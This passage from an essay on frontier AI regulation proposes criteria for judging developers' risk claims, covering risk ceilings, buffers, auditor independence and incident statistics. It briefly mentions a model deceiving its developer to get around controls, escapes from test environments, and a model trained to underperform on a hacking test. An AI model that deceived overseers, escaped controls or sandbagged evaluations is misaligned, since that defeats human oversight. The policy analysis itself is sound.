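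Fear of abuse is a good reason for quick hearings, published reasons and short orders, all of which the FRONTIER Act has. It doesn't explain why the court should ignore the harm of leaving a model available, or why Anthropic's draft lets outside evaluators certify themselves. Bullock also criticised self-certification, because evaluators without licences would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Cimino said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

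### Amodei's five rules

On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for a law that answers several of these criticisms. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes stronger legislation more likely than it was in October.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the five rules. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. The government could block a model's training or use if its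 abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm.

The last rule changes what the government has to prove. The October draft requires officials to forecast a particular kind of catastrophe and convince a judge that it is imminent. Under the November outline, they would compare what a model can do with how well its developer has protected it, both of which a regulator can test. This capability threshold could become outdated as attackers improve, but it would still be much easier to apply in time, as long as someone other than the developer sets the limits and judges the safeguards.

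The waiting period, by contrast, applies to every powerful model, including harmless ones, which would normally count against it in a proportionality test. But officials wouldn't have to prove a model was dangerous, and a company couldn't avoid the wait by promising large benefits. If each new model helped build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is adopting for itself would allow up to 26, though training takes time too.

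Amodei's view that developers can change the size of the risks is a good argument for a necessity step, which the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk lacks, but it doesn't remove the need for balancing.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Regulators would not have to weigh the benefits of such a system, but they would still have to decide which systems the ban covers, and developers would have a strong incentive to say that theirs can be controlled.

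## Which criteria separate calibrated risk acceptance from complacency?

Whether a law relies on a ban, a licence or a court order, somebody has to judge a developer's claim that its model is safe enough. A company that accepted a risk carefully and a company that stopped checking years ago will make that claim in much the same words, so a regulator needs other ways to tell them apart. Each of the eight criteria below comes from an existing rule, case or argument, but no law or author uses the whole set.

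1. Somebody sets a ceiling on the risk beforehand, and benefits can't override it. HSE's unacceptable region works this way, apart from a narrow exception.
2. The assessor counts the harm from restricting the technology as well as the harm from allowing it. Sunstein faults the precautionary principle for neglecting the harm from restriction, and Calvin faults Anthropic's draft bill for neglecting the harm from permission.
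3. Benefits and harms face the same scale and the same standard of evidence. Walzer's planner breaks this rule when he weighs the deaths from one raid against the value of winning the war. Alexy's reliability factor shows how a verdict can flip when an assessor discounts only one side.
4. The assessor looks at total risk as well as marginal risk. This is the remedy for baseline drift.
5. The burden of proof on the developer rises as a decision becomes harder to reverse. The German collider ruling lets the state act on a lower probability when the danger is greater, and the Collingridge dilemma explains why reversibility matters too.
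6. Somebody compares the plan with safer alternatives that are actually available. ALARP requires this, and so does McMahan's necessity constraint.
7. The person who decides doesn't gain from the answer. Thiokol's managers, who overruled their engineers to accommodate a customer, are the warning here.
8. The rules specify what would tighten them as well as what would loosen them, and there is a record of refusals that cost somebody something. NASA had a launch constraint but waived it every time, while NIH's committee turned down a proposal to make its guidelines voluntary.

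The ceiling can conflict with the duty to count harm from restriction. If refusing a technology might also lead to a catastrophe, the risks of allowing it and refusing it could both exceed the ceiling. The regulator should then choose the option with the lower risk, much as ONR lets a dangerous plant keep running only when there is no safer alternative. But to keep every company from claiming this exception, the regulator should require evidence for it that is as good as the evidence of danger.

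### Connecting the ceiling to a test

A risk ceiling has no effect until it is tied to something measurable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of thresholds. The developer starts from a risk tolerance, such as a 1% yearly chance of a particular disaster. A risk indicator, usually a test score, shows how dangerous the model could be, and a control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. When the model reaches a risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching control threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they can.

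The arithmetic is simple if the safeguards remove a fixed share of the risk. Let T be the tolerance, R the yearly risk without safeguards, and m the share that the safeguards remove. The remaining risk is R × (1 − m), so the developer needs

m ≥ 1 − T ÷ R

As a hypothetical example, if T is 1% and R is 4%, the safeguards must remove at least 75% of the risk. If R is 10% for the next model, they must remove at least 90%. A developer whose best safeguards remove 85% could go ahead with the first model but would have to stop work on the next one. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice the main thing they can adjust is the model's capability.

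The weak point is R, which has to come from expert judgment. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. A test built from those tasks would measure risk better than an ordinary benchmark. But if the experts estimate R at 4% and it is really 12%, safeguards that remove 75% of the risk will leave 3%, three times the 1% tolerance.

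A numerical ceiling can also sound stricter than it is. Campos and colleagues give the example of tolerating a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. A developer exactly at that limit for ten years would have a 65% chance of contributing to at least one such attack.

### Margins for error

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts who tried to lay the groundwork for a common standard. A risk tier is a band of expected harm with responses fixed in advance, ranging from filters on a model's answers to a halt in development.

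Because the estimates will be somewhat wrong, Caputo and colleagues want a safety buffer below each boundary, with larger buffers and a heavier burden of proof in the higher tiers. Suppose the unacceptable tier begins at 1% a year and estimates could be wrong by a factor of three. A regulator would then refuse any model with an estimated risk above about 0.33%. If the developer planned to publish the weights, which nobody can recall once they are released, the regulator might use a factor of ten and refuse anything above 0.1%. Caputo and colleagues link the buffer to severity, not to irreversibility, but their reasoning also applies to irreversibility, because an error does less damage when it can be corrected.

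Reversibility is partly a design choice. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic wrote to the governor to oppose rules that would require "kill switches" for entire models. The company prefers targeted measures, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer. These are better for ordinary misuse because they don't interrupt service for everyone else. But a developer that can't shut down a whole model has made its release harder to reverse, so it should have to meet a higher standard of proof before release.

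A released model can also move into a higher tier even if the developer doesn't change it. Caputo and colleagues mention causes such as a skilled new group of attackers, a new way to bypass safeguards, and tools that make an old model more capable. A developer can list such events at release and commit to reassessing the model if one occurs.

Caputo and colleagues would leave benefits out of the tiers until people can measure them better. Advanced AI will probably help with medicine, but it is very hard to predict how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer. They suggest that benefits might one day qualify even a high-risk system for release, but they also hold that nobody should deploy a system whose risk exceeds what society tolerates. The first position seems to conflict with a risk ceiling that benefits can't override. The two are consistent if benefits can justify releasing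 a system in the middle tiers but not one in the top tier.

A regulator can set a risk budget, which lets a developer choose any combination of safeguards that brings the model into an acceptable tier, or it can require certain safeguards whatever they cost, such as protection against theft of the weights. Caputo and colleagues think the budget would encourage developers to invent cheaper safeguards. But unlike ALARP, it gives a developer that gets just below the tier's limit no reason to go further, even if another safeguard would cost almost nothing. A regulator could fix this by using the tier as a maximum and still asking what more the developer could reasonably do.

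### Who checks the developer?

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from autumn 2024 in which 166 experts rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set only by AI companies (−1.43) and mildly opposed thresholds set only by governments (−0.42).

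Private-sector respondents were less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.3). All of this is opinion and doesn't show that outside checks work. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey didn't cover whether thresholds are a good idea.

In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. An external auditor is better than none, but developers could still shop for a lenient one. CNA reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That condition would stop a company from buying a particular verdict, but the company could still replace a strict evaluator the following year.

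The draft bill is also weaker on this point than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set any, as Hashim notes. But the draft would keep auditors employed continuously and give them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would. Charlie Bullock praises both features in comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. An auditor who stays is more likely to notice a standard slipping from one model to the next. A regulator could keep that advantage and stop companies from choosing their own auditors by assigning the auditors itself and charging the companies for them.

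Campos and colleagues also want an audit function inside the company, protected from peer pressure and free to challenge decisions. Such an auditor might have helped on the call before the Challenger launch. But an internal auditor can still share their colleagues' belief that the product is safe, so they can't replace an external one.

### Five regimes compared

The table applies the criteria to five regimes. "Unclear" means that the evidence in the earlier sections doesn't settle the matter.

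| | ALARP | Nimrod safety case | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Leaked draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling that benefits can't override | Yes, with rare exceptions | Unclear | Partly: prohibited some experiments at first | No | Partly: fixes the harm but not its probability |
| Harm from allowing and from restricting | Partly: leaves out losses to users | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, on paper | Partly: the final balancing names only harm from blocking |
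| Same scale and standard of evidence | Partly: favours safety on purpose | No: relied on a long record | Partly: tested the harms, but benefits unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Total as well as marginal risk | Partly: covers a site, not an industry | No: missed the fatal hazard | Unclear | Yes, but with no limit on the total | No: looks at one model at a time |
| Burden rises with irreversibility | Partly: rises with the risk | Unclear | Partly: rose with the danger | No | No |
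| Safer alternatives | Yes | No, for the fatal hazard | Yes: containment and weakened bacteria | Partly: looks to competitors' safeguards | Partly: officials must rule out alternatives to blocking |
| Independent decider | Partly: the company argues, but an inspector can refuse | In name only | Partly: the funder decided, with outside advice | No, though outsiders must approve some reports | Yes for blocking, no for evaluation |
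| Triggers for tightening, and costly refusals | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: regular reports but few fixed triggers | Weak: Congress would have to tighten it |

Adding up the entries would be a mistake, because one overlooked hazard was enough to destroy the Nimrod, and a regime that met every other criterion could fail the same way. The criteria also describe rules better than conduct. Anthropic's policy didn't require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview or delay its next model, so those decisions are much stronger evidence about the people now running the company than about what the policy would make their successors do.

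The entries for the draft bill could easily change. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the findings section is empty and that penalties and time limits are still bracketed or blank. The bill would have outside evaluators assess models every 180 days, which would provide a regular chance to notice problems. But the department could not define what counts as a safe model, so it couldn't raise the standard if those assessments turned out badly.

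Congress may also have turned to other bills. By December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three other serious ones, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the greatest burden of proof on developers by requiring approval before they release an advanced model.

A more serious problem with the table is that the criteria came partly from the Nimrod and recombinant DNA cases, so it isn't surprising that they favour the recombinant DNA guidelines. In a fair test, assessors would score new cases without knowing how each regime had turned out, and somebody else would compare the scores with what happened. Even that would be difficult, because disasters are rare and a complacent regime can be lucky for decades. Until somebody tries it, the criteria are only a plausible checklist, and there is no evidence about how much weight each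 one deserves.

### What a track record can show

Forecasters use "calibrated" narrowly, to mean that events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. A regulator can partly check this.

Suppose a developer says that each of its releases carries a 1% risk of a serious incident, and that after 20 releases, three have had one. If the developer was right and the releases were independent, the chance of three or more would be

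1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) − (190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸) ≈ 0.1%

The subtracted terms are the chances of no incidents, one incident and two incidents. Either something very unlikely has happened or the developer's 1% estimate was too low, so the regulator should insist on a higher estimate before the next release. A single incident would be only weak evidence against the estimate, since there is an 18% chance of at least one even if the estimate is right.

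A regulator who waits for three incidents will rarely accuse an honest developer, but she will also miss a lot:

| True risk per release | Chance of two or more incidents in 20 releases | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 26% | 8% |
| 10% | 61% | 32% |
| 20% | 93% | 79% |

If the true risk is 5%, five times what the developer claimed, she will fail to notice more than nine times in ten. Acting after two incidents instead of three catches more errors and still wrongly suspects an accurate developer less than 2% of the time. Two incidents seems the better threshold if the only consequence is a new review of the estimate.

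A clean record is even weaker evidence, as it was for the shuttle. If each release carried a risk of about 14%, 20 releases in a row would still be free of incidents 5% of the time. So a regulator who has seen 20 clean releases can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 14%. She would need about 300 clean releases to lower that limit to 1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. She can therefore use a record to catch an estimate that is far too low, but not to confirm that a risk is very small.

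The calculation also assumes that the releases are independent, but a developer's models often share safeguards. If all three incidents came from one flaw in a filter, they are closer to a single incident, and the 0.1% figure overstates the evidence against the estimate. Shared safeguards also make a clean record less reassuring, because 20 incident-free releases that rely on the same untested filter are not 20 independent pieces of evidence of safety.

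Someone also has to define an incident before the counting starts. In the framework behind its draft bill, Anthropic counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A broader definition is better for checking estimates, because harmless escapes from a test environment are more common than injuries and so produce a useful record sooner.

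A regulator can learn much faster by testing smaller claims. If a developer says its filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests, an outside tester can send 1,000 and expect about ten to succeed. If 30 succeed, the claim is almost certainly wrong, and the regulator knows this without waiting for an attack. In the formula from Campos and colleagues, this test helps check m, the share of risk that the safeguards remove. It doesn't check R, the risk without safeguards, and real attackers may try methods the tester didn't.

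Forecasts of a model's abilities are another source of evidence. Caputo and colleagues want developers to predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do, and then compare the prediction with tests during and after training. A developer could make dozens of these forecasts for each model. If its models are repeatedly more capable than it predicted, it shouldn't be trusted when it predicts that the next one will stay below a dangerous threshold.

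### Could companies game the criteria?

Developers would certainly try to game these criteria. Schuett and colleagues list Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, among the challenges in their survey. A developer might train a model to do badly on a known hacking test, or choose a baseline that makes its contribution look small. It might also announce a product it never meant to sell, then withdraw it to satisfy the demand for costly refusals.

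Using several criteria together makes it harder for a developer to benefit from misstating risk. A developer that understates the risk to get below the ceiling raises the chance that later incidents will contradict its estimate. One that overstates the risk to protect its forecasting record gets closer to the ceiling and may lose the release. In theory, this makes honest estimates the safest policy. In practice, the pressure favors understatement, because the ceiling applies immediately, while incidents may not expose a fivefold understatement within 20 releases. That is a good reason to test the smaller claims rather than wait for incidents.

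Fake refusals are easier to deal with. A refusal should count only if the company had already scheduled the release or the training, and an outsider can see what the company lost by delaying. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would probably qualify, because it had planned a public release for October. Even when a refusal is real, a regulator should use it only to check that the process can produce one, never as a reason to be more lenient with the company later.

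Some gaming would still succeed, because a developer can argue about what counts as a "serious" incident or a "real" alternative even if outside testers keep part of a test secret. Anthropic's changes to its thresholds show how hard it is to tell an honest correction from a convenient one. The best protection is to have someone other than the developer approve changes to the criteria, and to apply both the old and new versions to the next model. If the model fails the old version and passes the new one, people can at least see that the change decided the outcome.

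### Would they block useful technology?

A safety buffer means a regulator will occasionally refuse a model whose true risk was acceptable. With a limit of 1% and the factor of three, she would refuse a model whose estimated risk was 0.5%, even if that estimate was exactly right. Patients who might have benefited from that model would probably never know they had missed it.

Several of the criteria guard against excessive restriction. The assessor has to count what people lose from a restriction, consider narrower options such as giving hospitals access first, and specify what evidence would lead her to relax the rules. NIH's experiments are a good example of the last criterion. A regulator who refuses to approve a model should similarly be able to name the test that would change her mind.

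She should also not demand proof that can't exist. A statistical record showing a risk below 1% would require about 300 clean releases, and the developer can't make any until she approves the first one. The criteria instead require a reasoned argument, tests of the parts that can be tested, and a margin for the rest.

A ceiling on risk that benefits can't override will, by design, prohibit some useful technologies that a cost-benefit analysis would accept. People who agree with Bostrom's comparison with surgery will consider this a bad mistake. The case for the ceiling is that promised benefits are the easiest part of the calculation to inflate, and that a society can't learn from a catastrophe it doesn't survive. That case is much weaker for harms that people can repair, so the absolute ceiling should cover only the most serious harms.

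### Who chooses the number?

The criteria require a ceiling but don't specify its level. Caputo and colleagues leave that to public deliberation and governments, while Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through democratically legitimate procedures. A critic could say that this returns the most important decision to politicians, who may want to please an industry or beat a rival country.

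As Campos and colleagues point out, however, a developer that states no risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders mostly can't tell what it is. Voters can compare the limit with those for aircraft and chemical plants, and ask why AI companies are allowed more risk, only if it is made public, for example by a minister announcing a limit of 1% a year.

A voluntary ceiling also binds only the companies that keep to it. InfoCom reports that Amodei himself argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Only governments can impose the same limit on every developer in a country, and extending it across borders would require an agreement between them. People in countries with no advanced AI companies would still have little say in a risk they share.

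Caputo and colleagues suggest finding out what risks people will accept through surveys, or studies of the risks they already take. The Australian survey is a reason for caution, because people's answers seemed to depend on whether a question mentioned benefits. A government could put both kinds of question to the same people and show them where their answers conflict. It should do this before any particular model is waiting for approval. Once a company has a finished product and customers who want it, the argument is likely to be about that product, and the ceiling will tend to end up just above its level of risk.
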